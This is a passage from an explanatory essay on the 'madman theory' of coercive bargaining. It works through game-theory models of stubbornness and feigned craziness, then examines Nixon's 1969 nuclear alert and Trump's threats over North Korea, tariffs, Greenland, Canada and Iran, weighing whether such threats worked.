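An imitator also needs the mad to reliably carry out refused threats and to do no harm when the target concedes. Suppose they carry out only half of their refused threats. For a threat to have a credibility of 0.3, 60 per cent of the people making it must then be mad, so sane bargainers can bluff only about 3.5 per cent of the time. If the mad carry out only a quarter of their refused threats, the target should refuse even someone it knows to be mad. And if they do the harm whether or not the target concedes, the target should always refuse.

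### When both sides may be stubborn

In many negotiations either side can hold out for as long as it likes, and both may be pretending to be stubborn. Abreu and Gul (2000), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, analysed two players dividing something worth 1. Each demands a share, and the two shares add up to more than 1. Either player may be stubborn, meaning he always demands the same share, accepts any offer at least that good and rejects everything else. A reasonable player can make the same demand and stick to it.

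A stubborn bargainer is much milder than someone who threatens a war, but he harms both sides in a similar way, because what they are dividing loses value to them while they wait. The longer he holds out, the more reason the other side has to believe he is stubborn, since a reasonable player might have given in by then. A bluffer in the one-shot example had no chance to build a reputation this way.

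A reasonable player who offers a compromise reveals that he is reasonable, while his opponent may still be stubborn. The opponent then does best to keep acting stubborn, and the player who has revealed himself soon gives in. If the players can make offers frequently, each player's only real options are therefore to hold out or to accept the other's demand. Economists call this a war of attrition.

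How quickly each player gives in depends on what the other loses by waiting. Call the players i and j, let a_i and a_j be the shares they demand, and let r_j be the rate at which delay reduces the value of a deal to j. By conceding now, j gets 1 − a_i, so waiting costs him r_j(1 − a_i) per unit of time. What he hopes for is that i will concede first. He would then get a_j instead of 1 − a_i, an improvement of a_i + a_j − 1. For j to be indifferent between waiting and conceding, i has to concede at the rate:

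r_j(1 − a_i) / (a_i + a_j − 1)

If i conceded faster than this, j would simply wait. If i conceded more slowly, j would give in at once.

Suppose that each player demands 0.6 and that delay costs each of them 10 per cent of the value per month. The rate is then 0.1 × 0.4 / 0.2, or 0.2 per month. If each player has a 5 per cent chance of being stubborn, his reputation grows as follows for as long as he holds out:

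| Months | Chance that he would hold out this long | Chance that he is stubborn if he has |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 5% |
| 5 | 37% | 14% |
| 10 | 14% | 37% |
| 15 | 5% | 100% |

After 15 months, every reasonable player would have conceded. In general, this takes −ln(z) divided by the concession rate, where z is the player's initial chance of being stubborn. Both players' chances of being stubborn must reach 1 at the same moment. If one player's chance were going to reach 1 first, the other player would concede as soon as it did. Anticipating this, the first player would stop conceding shortly beforehand, which contradicts the steady rate of concession.

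When the two players would take different lengths of time, the one who would take longer is in the weaker position and must concede at the start with some probability. Suppose one player has a 5 per cent chance of being stubborn and the other has a 1 per cent chance, but they are otherwise identical. On their own they would take 15 and 23 months, so the second player concedes immediately with probability 0.8. If he doesn't, his chance of being stubborn rises to 5 per cent, the same as the first player's. The first player can therefore expect 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4, or 0.56, while the second can expect only 0.4 if he is reasonable, a large gap given that their initial chances of being stubborn differed by only four percentage points.

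A player is also weaker if he demands more or if his opponent is more patient. Suppose both players are equally patient and have a 5 per cent chance of being stubborn, but one demands 0.6 and the other 0.7. The greedier player then gives way at the start about 53 per cent of the time. He offers his opponent only 0.3, so the opponent loses little by waiting. To keep the opponent willing to accept that offer, the greedier player has to concede slowly, so his reputation for stubbornness grows more slowly too.

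This waiting destroys value even though the players nearly always agree in the end. If each has a 5 per cent chance of being stubborn, they fail to agree only when both are stubborn, which happens on average once in 400 negotiations. When both demand 0.6, a reasonable player gets 0.4 on average, the same as he would get by conceding immediately. Two such players expect 0.8 between them, so delay wastes a fifth of what they are dividing. If both demand 0.8, they expect only 0.4 between them and waste three-fifths.

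The waste usually disappears as stubborn players become very rare. In the example where one player demands 0.6 and the other 0.7, the greedier one gives way immediately about 97 per cent of the time if each has a one-in-a-million chance of being stubborn. Players who can choose among many demands therefore avoid being the greedier one, so they make nearly compatible demands and agree almost at once. A player who loses value from delay at half the other's rate gets about two-thirds. But if the only stubborn types on either side demand 0.6, and the players are equally patient and equally likely to be stubborn, a fifth of the value is wasted however rare the stubborn types are.

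Bluffing is also limited when reasonable players can choose among several demands. The more often they make a particular demand, the less likely it is that someone making it is truly stubborn. So they may imitate several types of stubborn player instead of all copying the greediest.

Abreu and Gul showed that, once the players have made their opening demands, the order in which they make offers doesn't affect the outcome, provided both can make offers frequently. But the outcome does depend on how stubborn the stubborn players are. Suppose one type demands 0.6 but will accept 80 per cent of that, or 0.48. If an opponent offered 0.48, the stubborn type would accept, but a reasonable player might refuse, reveal that he is reasonable and bargain for more. Offering a compromise would then no longer amount to giving in, and the order of offers could matter again.

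The model also assumes that both players know how likely each is to be stubborn. Real negotiators could hardly tell a 1 per cent chance from a 5 per cent chance, yet in the example that difference decides who will probably give in. The model is therefore better at explaining why people hold out than at predicting who will win. Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2015), in *Bargaining and reputation*, tested it in a laboratory by introducing stubborn types, and found that subjects did imitate them.

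### Wars between sane leaders

Imitators can waste money by holding out, and they can also start wars. *War with Crazy Types* (Acharya and Grillo 2015) begins with a simple game between two countries, A and B. A's leader can keep the peace or attack. If he attacks, B's leader can surrender or retaliate, and if she retaliates, A's leader can accept an armistice or choose total war. A sane leader of A would choose the armistice, so B's leader would retaliate if she were sure he was sane. Expecting this, he would not attack, because an armistice is worse for A than peace.

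Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that A's leader is crazy, meaning here that he always attacks and always chooses total war. B's leader gets 1 from surrender, 1.1 from an armistice and 0 from total war. Her critical risk is (1.1 − 1)/1.1, or about 9 per cent. As in the one-shot example, sane leaders of A imitate crazy ones just often enough that about 9 per cent of attacks come from crazy leaders. The overall chance of an attack is therefore 11 per cent, with 1 per cent from crazy leaders and 10 per cent from sane ones. B's leader retaliates about 91 per cent of the time.

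War, including war that ends in an armistice, thus breaks out about 10 per cent of the time, although only 1 per cent of A's leaders are crazy. Just over 90 per cent of these wars are between two sane leaders. The result depends heavily on how much an armistice is worth to B. If it were worth 2 to her instead of 1.1, her critical risk would be 50 per cent, and the chance of war would fall to 1 per cent.

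Acharya and Grillo then let either leader be crazy and let B's leader offer a settlement after an attack. A crazy leader of A accepts only an offer that is better for him than peace. A crazy leader of B makes a stingy offer and chooses total war if A rejects it. They identify two motives for sane leaders. The reputation motive is to pretend to be crazy to get a better settlement, but not so often that opponents stop believing it. The defence motive is to avoid conceding too readily, because easy concessions would encourage the other side to pretend. If opponents come to think that a leader is probably sane, the reputation motive makes her less aggressive because she can't pretend as often, but the defence motive makes her more aggressive because she can no longer rely on her reputation for protection.

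When both leaders are probably sane, each sometimes pretends to be crazy, but A's leader does no better on average than he would under peace, and B's leader does worse. A's leader would do better if he could commit to pretending less often, but B's leader would have no reason to believe him. The madman strategy benefits A's leader only when B's leader is probably sane and already thinks he is fairly likely to be crazy. If she is too likely to be crazy, he keeps the peace.

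These results depend heavily on what crazy leaders want. In the model, a crazy leader of A demands little enough that B's leader would rather buy him off than fight him to an armistice. If his demands were too high for that, she would never meet them, and a sane leader would gain nothing by imitating him. The model also rules out a crazy leader who demands more each time somebody appeases him. Acharya and Grillo acknowledge this and suggest studying such leaders in later work. The omission is important because the fear of endless demands made Bush's officials see little point in bargaining with Saddam Hussein.

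### Where real toughness might come from

Pretending to be unreasonable works only if some people really are unreasonable, and the models so far assume that such people exist. *A Bargaining Theory of Conflict with Evolutionary Preferences* (2017), by Andrew Little and Thomas Zeitzoff, offers an account of how they could arise. In the model, what people want from a conflict can differ from the resources they get out of it, and people who end up with more resources have more descendants. Some people are "irrationally" tough, rejecting low offers even when fighting will leave them with fewer resources.

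Being unable to accept a low offer could be an advantage. Suppose two rivals are dividing 100 and a fight would leave each of them with 40. An ordinary person would accept any offer above 40. A tough person, who can't bear to take less than 55, would rather fight than accept 50, although fighting would make him poorer. If his rival is ordinary and knows this, she will offer him 55, because that leaves her with 45 instead of the 40 she would get from a fight. The tough person ends up richer and has more children. But as tough people become common, they meet each other more often. Two of them want at least 110 between them, which is more than the 100 available, so they fight and get 40 each.

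In Little and Zeitzoff's model, too, toughness brings better bargains but more wasteful conflict, and the biases that evolve make some conflict inevitable. Konrad and Morath (2015) found a related result for small groups, such as the countries of one region. In these groups, evolution favours players who reject some peaceful divisions they would accept if they cared only about their own payoffs.

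People with evolved toughness really will fight if they have to, and their existence may explain why bluffers have anyone to imitate. Their toughness helps them only if others can see it. In the example, a rival who didn't know the tough person's preferences might offer 45, and the two would then fight.

McManus objects that this model and Acharya and Grillo's both rest on narrow definitions of madness and particular assumptions about bargaining. The objection is fair, because kinds of madness differ in how much an imitator gains and how easily he is believed. A tough person in the evolutionary model has extreme preferences and rejects bad offers consistently, while someone who lashes out at random gives his rival no clear reason to offer him more. Evolution could plausibly have produced many people who would refuse a bad deal out of pride, so a haggler who pretends to be one of them is easy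 to believe. A leader who pretends he would start a nuclear war and destroy his own country over a demand is harder to believe, because evolution is much less likely to have produced many people who really would.

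## Nixon and Trump: the strategy in practice

In 1969 Richard Nixon tried to persuade the Soviet Union and North Vietnam that he was angry and reckless enough to use nuclear weapons. He had become president that January after promising to end the Vietnam War, in which American troops were defending South Vietnam against communist guerrillas and the North Vietnamese army. He wanted North Vietnam to withdraw its troops from the South when the Americans left, but its negotiators in Paris refused.

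The name "madman theory" comes from a 1978 memoir by H. R. Haldeman, Nixon's chief of staff. Sechser and Fuhrmann (2017) quote the passage in *The Madman Myth*. "I call it the Madman Theory, Bob," Nixon says, and explains that he wants the North Vietnamese to think he "might do anything to stop the war". His aides would let slip that he was obsessed with communism, couldn't be restrained when angry, and had his hand on the nuclear button. Nixon predicts that Ho Chi Minh, the North Vietnamese leader, will then be in Paris within two days, begging for peace.

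Haldeman's account is weak evidence on its own. He published it about ten years after the conversation, which he placed in 1968, and by then he had gone to prison for his part in the Watergate cover-up. The Bulwark's *‘Madman Theory’ Confronts a Real Madman* notes that Nixon repudiated the theory, and that State Department historians trace the phrase to Haldeman's memoir and not to any policy paper. The historian Suri reports in *Richard Nixon's Secret Plan to Bring Peace to Vietnam* that Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, also denied that a madman theory was ever in operation.

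But Haldeman didn't invent the idea, though he may have polished Nixon's words. Kissinger described much the same idea while he was still in office, telling a Pentagon official in August 1972 that the president's strategy was to "push so many chips into the pot" that the other side would think "we might be 'crazy'". The historians Burr and Kimball (2015) released a note of this conversation.

Nixon thought he had seen the strategy work when he was vice president. The Korean War ended in 1953, and President Eisenhower believed that a nuclear warning to China had helped end it. When Eisenhower repeated this claim in 1965, State Department officials searched the files and found only vague messages that someone might have read as a nuclear threat. Burr and Kimball (2022), in *Nuclear Threats and Alerts*, give more weight to Stalin's death, conventional bombing and greater flexibility among the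 communist negotiators.

Nixon also admired Khrushchev. In an article for History News Network, Kimball quotes Nixon as saying that the Soviet leader's reputation for rashness "scared the hell out of people". Nixon copied this behavior even though he had come home from Moscow in 1959 believing that Khrushchev's moods were an act.

### The warnings of 1969

Within days of taking office, Nixon and Kissinger discussed with the Pentagon how to "jar" the North Vietnamese. In February the Joint Chiefs' staff drew up a list of real or pretended military operations. The most startling was a feigned "technical escalation", in which experts on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons would visit the Far East while diplomats dropped hints. Melvin Laird, the defence secretary, passed the list on but told Kissinger that the disadvantages impressed him more than the likely gains. Kissinger asked for something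 with a lower profile.

The White House then tried to bluff Hanoi into thinking the United States was about to close the port of Haiphong. From the spring, navy aircraft practised laying mines at Subic Bay in the Philippines. The bluff did not change Hanoi's position. Two US Senate investigators noticed that the navy had shipped 1,000 mines to the bay and that nobody could explain why.

In July, Nixon asked Jean Sainteny, a Frenchman with contacts in Hanoi, to pass on an unwritten warning that he would take "measures of great consequence and force" unless the Paris talks had produced a solution by 1 November. In early August he told Romania's president, who was likely to repeat it to the North Vietnamese, that he did not make idle threats. On 27 September, by prior arrangement, Nixon telephoned Kissinger while Kissinger was meeting the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. According to the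 record of the meeting, reproduced in *Nixon's Nuclear Ploy* (Burr and Kimball, 2002), Nixon wanted Dobrynin to know that "the train had just left the station".

The United States had a plan for an attack, which the White House called Duck Hook. The navy drafted it in July as an operation to mine Haiphong, and Kissinger's staff later added the bombing of cities and industry. A September version also included two nuclear options, one against mountain passes between North Vietnam and Laos and the other against railways from China. Burr and Kimball think this may be the only time Nixon's planners put nuclear options on paper. There is no sign that Nixon came close to choosing them, and Burr and Kimball write that he thought nuclear weapons militarily unusable in Vietnam.

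Nixon dropped the plan in early October. Opponents of the war were planning huge protests for mid-October and mid-November, and he feared that an attack between the two would provoke a "massive adverse reaction". Laird had also sent him a severe critique of the military's version of the plan. According to the critique, the United States might lose more than 100 aircraft in five days, and the CIA thought a blockade would disrupt North Vietnam only temporarily. Nixon had set a deadline for his threat, but instead of carrying it out he ordered a nuclear alert.

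### The secret alert

On 9 October Kissinger's office asked the Pentagon for a plan to show the Soviet Union that the United States was getting ready "for any eventuality on or about 1 November". The next day General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, alerted his commanders around the world. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Increased Readiness Posture* (1969) ordered the nuclear bomber force to stop all training flights from eight in the morning on 13 October and to take actions that the Soviets could detect but that "should not be threatening".

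Cancelling the bombers' training flights let more of them wait on the ground ready for war. On 17 October Wheeler ordered the navy to put as many missile submarines to sea as it could and to watch Soviet ships heading for North Vietnam. The bombers began flying again on 18 October. Two days later the destroyer *Orleck* intercepted a Soviet merchant ship, the *Svirsk*, and sent up a small drone helicopter that filmed the crew noticing it. The bombers stood down again on 25 October, and from 27 October some of them flew with nuclear weapons on board in Operation Giant Lance. Wheeler's staff ended the alert early on 30 October.

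Accounts of Giant Lance differ. Suri describes 18 B-52s racing from the western United States towards the eastern border of the Soviet Union, and Sechser and Fuhrmann write that the bombers turned back just short of Soviet airspace. But the order that Burr and Kimball describe put the aircraft in an orbit over eastern Alaska, not far from an American air base. If the crews followed that order, Soviet radar operators would have had much less reason to worry than the first two accounts suggest.

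Nixon's officials took care not to frighten Moscow too much. They left the official alert level unchanged and ruled out extra reconnaissance flights near Soviet territory because these might cause an incident. They also hid the alert from the American public and their allies, and did not tell even the officers carrying it out what it was for. On 6 November Wheeler complained to Laird that he could not measure the alert's success because "the objectives of the test are unknown".

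The alert was nevertheless dangerous. The Pentagon had already scheduled an annual exercise in which officers practised sending nuclear strike orders. Intelligence officials warned that the Soviets might intercept a practice order, see real American forces preparing for war, and link the two. Laird wanted to postpone the alert, Kissinger refused, and the Pentagon limited the exercise to officials around Washington. Sagan and Suri (2003), in *The Madman Nuclear Alert*, concluded that the operation "produced the worst of all worlds" because it was both ineffective and dangerous. They also found that commanders resisted or ignored some of the president's orders and carried out others more vigorously than he had asked. According to the paper's abstract, a foreign observer trying to judge Nixon's state of mind from the movements of his forces would therefore have been seeing, in part, the habits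 of his generals.

### What Moscow and Hanoi did

The Soviet navy noticed American ships in the Gulf of Aden, and some Soviet ships reversed course in the Red Sea on 21 October. Six days later the CIA reported that it had seen "no reflection of acute concern". Censors have blacked out most of that report and others like it because the reports drew on intercepted communications, so the Soviets may have noticed more than the public record shows. Burr and Kimball found no mention of the alert in the memoirs of Soviet officials.

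Nixon had somewhat more success in making himself appear unstable. Shortly before the alert, he told Kissinger to shake his head and tell Dobrynin that the president was "out of control". Sechser and Fuhrmann point out that Dobrynin reported to Moscow on Nixon's "growing emotionalism and lack of balance" over Vietnam. But Dobrynin could have found Nixon emotional without thinking that he would start a nuclear war. The Lawrence Journal-World's *Newly released papers show Soviets didn’t bite on Nixon’s ‘madman strategy’* (2002) reports that when Dobrynin met an American official a few days after the alert, he showed no knowledge of it and no concern.

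On 17 October, Haldeman wrote in his diary that Kissinger had "all sorts of signal-type activity" under way to jar the Soviets and North Vietnamese. Dobrynin had just asked to see Nixon, and Kissinger hoped this was a big break on Vietnam, but Moscow kept the same policy on the war and Hanoi kept the same position in Paris. The 1 November deadline passed without an attack. According to the Boston Globe (2005), the North Vietnamese ignored the alert, although both communist governments were so secretive that it is impossible to be sure what they thought of it.

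Historians don't fully agree on what the alert was for. The Federation of American Scientists' *Purpose of 1969 Nuclear Alert Remains a Mystery* (2011) reports that State Department historians with full access to the classified files found no definitive explanation. Nixon may have wanted Moscow to put pressure on Hanoi, or he may have wanted to deter a Soviet attack on China. The two communist powers had been fighting on their border, and American intelligence had reports that Soviet leaders were considering a strike on Chinese nuclear sites. The evidence for the Vietnam explanation looks stronger. Kissinger's request mentioned 1 November, the date of Nixon's ultimatum to Hanoi. Haldeman's diary names North Vietnam, and Nixon's staff filed the intelligence reports on Soviet reactions with their Vietnam papers. Soviet officers watching ships and radar screens had little chance of working out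 the alert's purpose, given that Americans who have read the secret files still can't settle it.

Historians think this kind of ambiguity is one of the main reasons the alert failed. A coercive threat has to tell the target what to do, and bombers over Alaska did not convey a demand about troop withdrawals from South Vietnam. There was also no crisis between Washington and Moscow at the time, so Burr and Kimball suggest that Soviet leaders may have found the alert pointless or not credible. Few people in Moscow thought Nixon was mad. McManus told Chakraborty of *The Indian Express* in April 2026 that Nixon acted mad too inconsistently to be believed, and that the Soviets came to regard him as their favourite American president to work with. According to political scientists writing in Lawfare, leaders also tend to acquire their reputations early in their time in office. Nixon had been a prominent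 politician for two decades before he tried to acquire a reputation for madness.

Even a frightened Soviet government might not have been able to help Nixon. The Soviet Union armed North Vietnam, but Hanoi could threaten to move closer to China whenever Moscow pressed it. Such limited influence over Hanoi greatly weakens a threat against Moscow. In the running example, a target gives in once the threat's credibility passes 0.3. If Moscow is the target and pressing Hanoi would work only one time in ten, then in the other nine cases Moscow would suffer the loss from conceding and Nixon would be just as likely to attack as before. His threat would then need a credibility of about 0.81.

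The argument that the alert made Moscow more cautious rests mainly on the fact that the Soviet Union did not attack China. Kissinger wrote in his memoirs that the United States had "raised our profile somewhat" to show that it was not indifferent to Soviet threats against Chinese nuclear sites. Dobrynin's cable suggests that Moscow was paying attention to Nixon's temper, which gave Soviet leaders good reason to handle him carefully. However, Moscow and Beijing had agreed to hold border talks before the alert began, which is a simpler explanation of why they did not go to war. Nobody has produced a Soviet document that connects a decision to the alert, though the censored intelligence reports might contain stronger evidence.

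Nixon kept using the tactic. During a crisis in Jordan in September 1970, he told reporters off the record that it was no bad thing if Moscow thought him capable of "irrational or unpredictable action". Kissinger ordered another alert in October 1973, during the Arab-Israeli war, after Leonid Brezhnev hinted that Soviet troops might intervene. Nixon, worn down by Watergate, was drunk and took no part in the decision. The Soviets did not intervene, but Burr and Kimball think Brezhnev had been bluffing.

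### The bombing of December 1972

Nixon eventually did much of what he had threatened. In May 1972, during a North Vietnamese offensive, he mined Haiphong harbour and resumed heavy bombing of the North. That October, Kissinger and the North Vietnamese negotiator Le Duc Tho agreed on peace terms that let North Vietnamese troops stay in the South. South Vietnam's president, Nguyen Van Thieu, rejected the terms, and by mid-December the talks had broken down. American B-52s bombed Hanoi and Haiphong from 18 to 29 December, with a pause for Christmas. The negotiators met again in January 1973 and signed an agreement on the 27th.

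Nixon's defenders argue that the bombing brought Hanoi back to the table and showed that he would stop at very little. The timing supports them, since the two sides settled within days of meeting again. His critics reply that the January agreement was nearly the same as the October one. John Negroponte, an aide to Kissinger, joked that the United States had bombed the North Vietnamese into accepting American concessions. Some historians think the bombing was meant for Thieu at least as much as for Hanoi, because he needed to believe that American aircraft would return if the North broke the agreement.

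The bombing probably changed, at most, when Hanoi signed and how willing Thieu was to go along. Nixon made the largest concession by dropping his 1969 demand that both armies withdraw. Burr and Kimball quote him telling his aide Alexander Haig in October 1972 that South Vietnam did not "have to survive forever", only for "a reasonable time". The result is also hard to credit to apparent madness, because by December the North Vietnamese already knew that Nixon would bomb their capital.

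### Trump and North Korea

Donald Trump has made his threats much more openly than Nixon did. In the Washington Examiner article *Trump walks a fine line between madness and the madman theory* (2026), James Boys of University College London writes that Trump does "openly and regularly" what Nixon did selectively and in secret. Boys's book, *US Grand Strategy and the Madman Theory*, traces the strategy from Eisenhower's time to the present and argues that it neither began nor ended with Nixon.

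Trump said during the 2016 campaign that the United States had to be more unpredictable. In 2017, during trade talks with South Korea, he reportedly told his negotiators to say of him, "This guy's so crazy he could pull out any minute." This is unusually direct evidence that he has used the tactic deliberately. The instruction reached the press within weeks, which also shows how hard the tactic is to use.

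Trump's first nuclear confrontation was with North Korea, over the nuclear weapons he wanted it to give up. On 8 August 2017 he threatened it with "fire and fury like the world has never seen", and officials discussed a limited "bloody nose" attack. North Korea tested its longest-range missile yet that November. Trump then changed course and met Kim Jong Un in Singapore in June 2018. Kim promised in general terms to work towards denuclearisation and paused his nuclear and long-range missile tests, while Trump suspended large military exercises with South Korea. Their next summit, in Hanoi in February 2019, ended without a deal. According to The Bulwark, the confrontation faded with no progress on the arsenal.

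Trump can fairly take credit for the pause in testing and the first meeting between a sitting American president and a North Korean leader. Fear of Trump may have contributed to both, but North Korea was also under heavy sanctions, and it was a good time for Kim to start bargaining because he had just shown that his missiles could probably reach the United States.

### Tariffs and Greenland

Trump returned to office in January 2025 and soon began threatening other countries with tariffs. On 1 February he ordered tariffs of 25 per cent on most goods from Canada and Mexico, and demanded that they do more to stop migrants and fentanyl from entering the United States. Two days later, after Mexico promised to send 10,000 troops to the border and Canada promised to appoint a fentanyl "tsar", he postponed the tariffs for a month. He imposed them on 4 March, then two days later exempted goods that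 complied with the three countries' trade agreement, which made up about half of imports from Mexico and 38 per cent of those from Canada.

On 2 April, which he called "liberation day", Trump announced tariffs on nearly every country. The higher rates took effect on 9 April. Within hours, after a sharp fall in the price of American government bonds, he suspended the higher rates for 90 days for every country except China, which had retaliated. The two governments pushed their tariffs on each other above 100 per cent before cutting them steeply on 12 May. By then China had made few concessions beyond undoing its own retaliation.

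The European Union gave up more. On 23 May Trump threatened it with a 50 per cent tariff, which he postponed two days later, and in July he threatened 30 per cent instead. On 27 July the EU accepted a 15 per cent tariff on most of its exports, agreed to remove its own tariffs on American industrial goods, and did not retaliate. Japan and South Korea accepted 15 per cent at about the same time. Counting Trump's reversals while ignoring these real concessions is misleading.

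Trump's demand for Greenland, a self-governing territory of Denmark, failed more clearly. In January 2025 he had refused to rule out taking it by force. On 17 January 2026 he threatened eight European countries with tariffs of 10 per cent from 1 February, rising to 25 per cent in June, unless they agreed to an American purchase of the island. Four days later, at Davos, he ruled out force and dropped the tariff threat, citing the "framework" of a deal he had discussed with the head of NATO. Denmark had not agreed to sell. Fortune (2026) published a critique that month arguing that Trump had repeatedly raised the stakes and then backed down, "mostly without receiving obvious concessions".

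In the most recent case, the United States and Canada were negotiating over trade in August 2026 while Trump was imposing tariffs of 50 per cent. Canada walked out, and on 22 August its prime minister, Mark Carney, announced retaliatory tariffs. "We got attacked," he said. Zeitzoff (2026), in *It's a Mad World*, writes that Trump had belittled Canada, called for annexing it, and made demands on a wide range of subjects, including the trucking industry and the status of the French language. Days later, Trump signed an order renaming Lake Ontario "Lake America".

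Canada's decision makes sense if its leaders had little assurance that conceding would end the demands. A government that thinks its neighbour wants to annex it has no reason to expect a concession on trucking to be the last. Voters would probably also have punished Carney for giving in to a man who mocked their country, so the same insults may have made conceding politically riskier as well as less useful.

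Trump barely needed to seem mad for any of these threats to be believable. A tariff hurts the country that imposes it, but far less than a nuclear war would, and his interviews praising tariffs since the 1980s gave foreign governments reason to believe him. Hurst and Moore took the "liberation day" tariffs as a test of the assumption that political leaders act rationally. Trump may have been wrong about what tariffs do for the American economy, but if he thought they would help it, imposing them was an ordinary attempt to get what he wanted.

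### The war with Iran

In June 2025, Trump demanded that Iran stop enriching uranium. On 19 June, the White House said he would decide within two weeks whether to attack. American aircraft bombed three nuclear sites about two days later. This was a form of unpredictability, but its main effect was military surprise, and Iran had made no concession by then.

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again in late February 2026. By April, Trump was demanding that Iran reopen the Strait of Hormuz, the sea route for much of the Gulf's oil, and threatening to "end a whole civilisation". Early that month, he announced a two-week ceasefire instead. Chakraborty reports that Iran remained defiant and struck oil facilities in the Gulf states, while Israel kept attacking southern Lebanon. According to The Bulwark, the status of the strait was still in doubt. In August, Boys wrote that each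 claim of impending peace had led to more fighting, and late that month Zeitzoff was still asking whether the strait was open.

It is hard to show either that the threat produced the ceasefire or that it failed. Iran accepted a pause in the fighting, but it might have wanted one anyway after weeks of bombing. Trump also had reasons to want a pause, including the price of oil. Anyone who credits the threat has to explain why Iran conceded so little when Trump had threatened to destroy its civilisation. The simplest explanation is that Iranian leaders did not expect him to carry out the threat.

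McManus told Chakraborty that Trump's behaviour during the war fitted both kinds of madness that she thinks can make threats more credible. He kept changing his stated aims, which made him look unpredictable, and his willingness to shock people at home and abroad suggested an unusual indifference to consequences. But she also thought that Iran may have stalled in negotiations because it did not trust a madman to keep the peace. Iran had reason for that distrust whatever it thought of Trump's character, because in June 2025 Israel had attacked two days before Iranian and American negotiators were due to meet, and Trump had then joined in.

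### Strategy or temperament

The White House calls Trump's approach "purposeful strategic ambiguity". Boys credits the madman theory with results including the trade agreement that replaced NAFTA in Trump's first term, new deals with Japan and South Korea, and higher military spending by NATO allies. He also points out that Trump has carried out many threats that people took for bluffs, such as leaving international bodies, imposing tariffs on allies and bombing Iran's nuclear sites.

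Boys is right that opponents who assume Trump is always bluffing will sometimes be badly wrong. But he explains the surprises by saying that Trump acted on "deeply held policy stances that he had embraced for decades". If so, Trump meant what he said, and these are poor examples of a sane leader pretending to be mad. Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine is another obvious cause of NATO allies' spending.

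Supporters also credit Trump with preventing wars. The historian Niall Ferguson agrees with Trump that Vladimir Putin would not have invaded Ukraine in 2022 if Trump had been president, a view Drezner disputes in *It's a Mad Mad Mad Madman's World*. The claim cannot be tested, but Russia was already fighting in eastern Ukraine throughout Trump's first term.

Critics doubt that Trump has a strategy at all. AlterNet's *Why the 'madman theory' doesn’t hold up* quotes the journalist Andrew Egger, who argues that Trump has never managed to hide his motives, which are usually "childishly simple". On this view, his tantrums are real, and foreign governments that understand what he wants can easily predict him.

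The dispute is hard to settle because the two accounts predict much the same behaviour. A strategist who wants to look volatile will shout, threaten and change his mind, and so will a volatile man. A leader may sometimes be both, losing his temper first and noticing afterwards that it was useful. Trump's 2017 order to his negotiators shows that he knows the tactic, but not that he was using it over Greenland or Lake Ontario.

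Zeitzoff thinks the problem is measurement. Political scientists who treat leaders as rational usually assume that they want money, power and re-election, because these are fairly easy to measure. Leaders also care about status, grievances and their place in history. Starting a trade war with Canada, a close ally, during a war with Iran looks senseless if the president wants only power and prosperity, but perhaps not if he also badly wants to humiliate Canada. However, an observer who can add any motive he likes can make any act look rational afterward, so an account of Trump's motives is useful only if it can predict which threats he will carry out next.

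The distinction may not matter much to an opponent. Iran's leaders needed to know how likely Trump was to attack and whether he would stop if they conceded. The origin of his temper mattered only as evidence about those two things.

### Kim, Putin and a reputation that lasts

McManus thinks that Trump has built up more of a madman image than most leaders, and that Kim is his closest counterpart. Kim came to seem both extreme and unpredictable by making extreme threats and killing his uncle and his brother in dramatic ways. Sechser and Fuhrmann note that South Korea's president once called Kim's mental state "uncontrollable", but others concluded from the same behaviour that he was quite rational.

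Putin's reputation was weaker and less durable. He came to look like a madman after invading Ukraine in 2022, and tried to convince Western governments that he did not mind the consequences of using nuclear weapons. McManus believes this image faded as the war dragged on and Putin did not use them. Opponents learn more about a leader each month that he has an apparent reason to carry out a threat and does not.

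The comparison with Kim supports the strategy less than it seems to. Kim has kept his nuclear weapons and stayed in power, apparently because attacking him would be extremely dangerous. He has been much less successful at winning concessions, such as an end to sanctions. Trump has mostly been trying to win concessions, which is harder than preventing an attack. McManus also expects allies who think Trump is mad to see the United States as less reliable, responsible and competent, a problem that matters less to an isolated dictator.

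### How reversals teach opponents

By May 2025, Wall Street traders were using the acronym TACO, for "Trump always chickens out". They had noticed that share prices fell when Trump announced a tariff and rose when he withdrew it, and some made money by betting on the withdrawal. Foreign governments could see the same pattern.

A leader's credibility can fall quickly when he backs down. Suppose an onlooker thinks a leader is equally likely to be firm, carrying out four out of five threats that are refused, or soft, carrying out one out of five. The credibility of his first threat is 0.5. If another country refuses and he backs down, the credibility of his next threat falls to 0.32, and if he backs down again it falls to about 0.24. A target with a critical risk of 0.3 should give in to either of the first two threats but refuse the third. If the leader then carries out his threat, his credibility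 returns to 0.32.

Trump has carried out some threats and dropped others, so opponents can't safely conclude that he always backs down. The bombing of Iran in 2025 probably made his later threats against Iran more believable, but Denmark could infer little from it about whether he would invade Greenland. Withdrawing a threat damages credibility only if the target refused the demand. Trump could say that Mexico had met his demand when he postponed his tariffs on it in February 2025, but it was much harder to say what Denmark had given him when he dropped the Greenland tariffs.

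Nixon's record is similar on a smaller scale. He gave Hanoi a deadline, let it pass, and substituted an alert designed not to alarm anyone. If the North Vietnamese learned anything about him in November 1969, it was that he might not enforce his ultimatums. Keeping the alert secret spared him public embarrassment but also limited how many people it could frighten. Trump has the opposite problem, because he makes and withdraws his threats in public. Fortune adds that Iran, Russia and China already expect an unstable world, so volatility frightens them less.

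In both records it is also hard to separate the effect of seeming mad from the effect of American power. Nixon's B-52s could wreck Hanoi whatever the North Vietnamese thought of his sanity. A 30 per cent tariff would have cost the EU a great deal even if a calm, conventional president had imposed it. Strength lowers the target's critical risk, while apparent madness is supposed to make the threat more credible. Either can make a target concede, so a concession alone doesn't show which one worked. Telling them apart would require comparing leaders who had similar forces and made similar demands but differed in how mad they seemed.

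## What statistics and experiments show

Researchers can't observe how 1969 would have gone under a calmer president, but they can compare many leaders who seemed mad to different degrees. McManus (2020), in *Crazy Like a Fox?*, compared leaders around the world and found that a reputation for madness hurts more often than it helps. Experiments give the tactic somewhat more support. Experimenters can change how mad someone seems while keeping everything else the same, but participants are not deciding whether to risk a war.

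### Counting insults in the news

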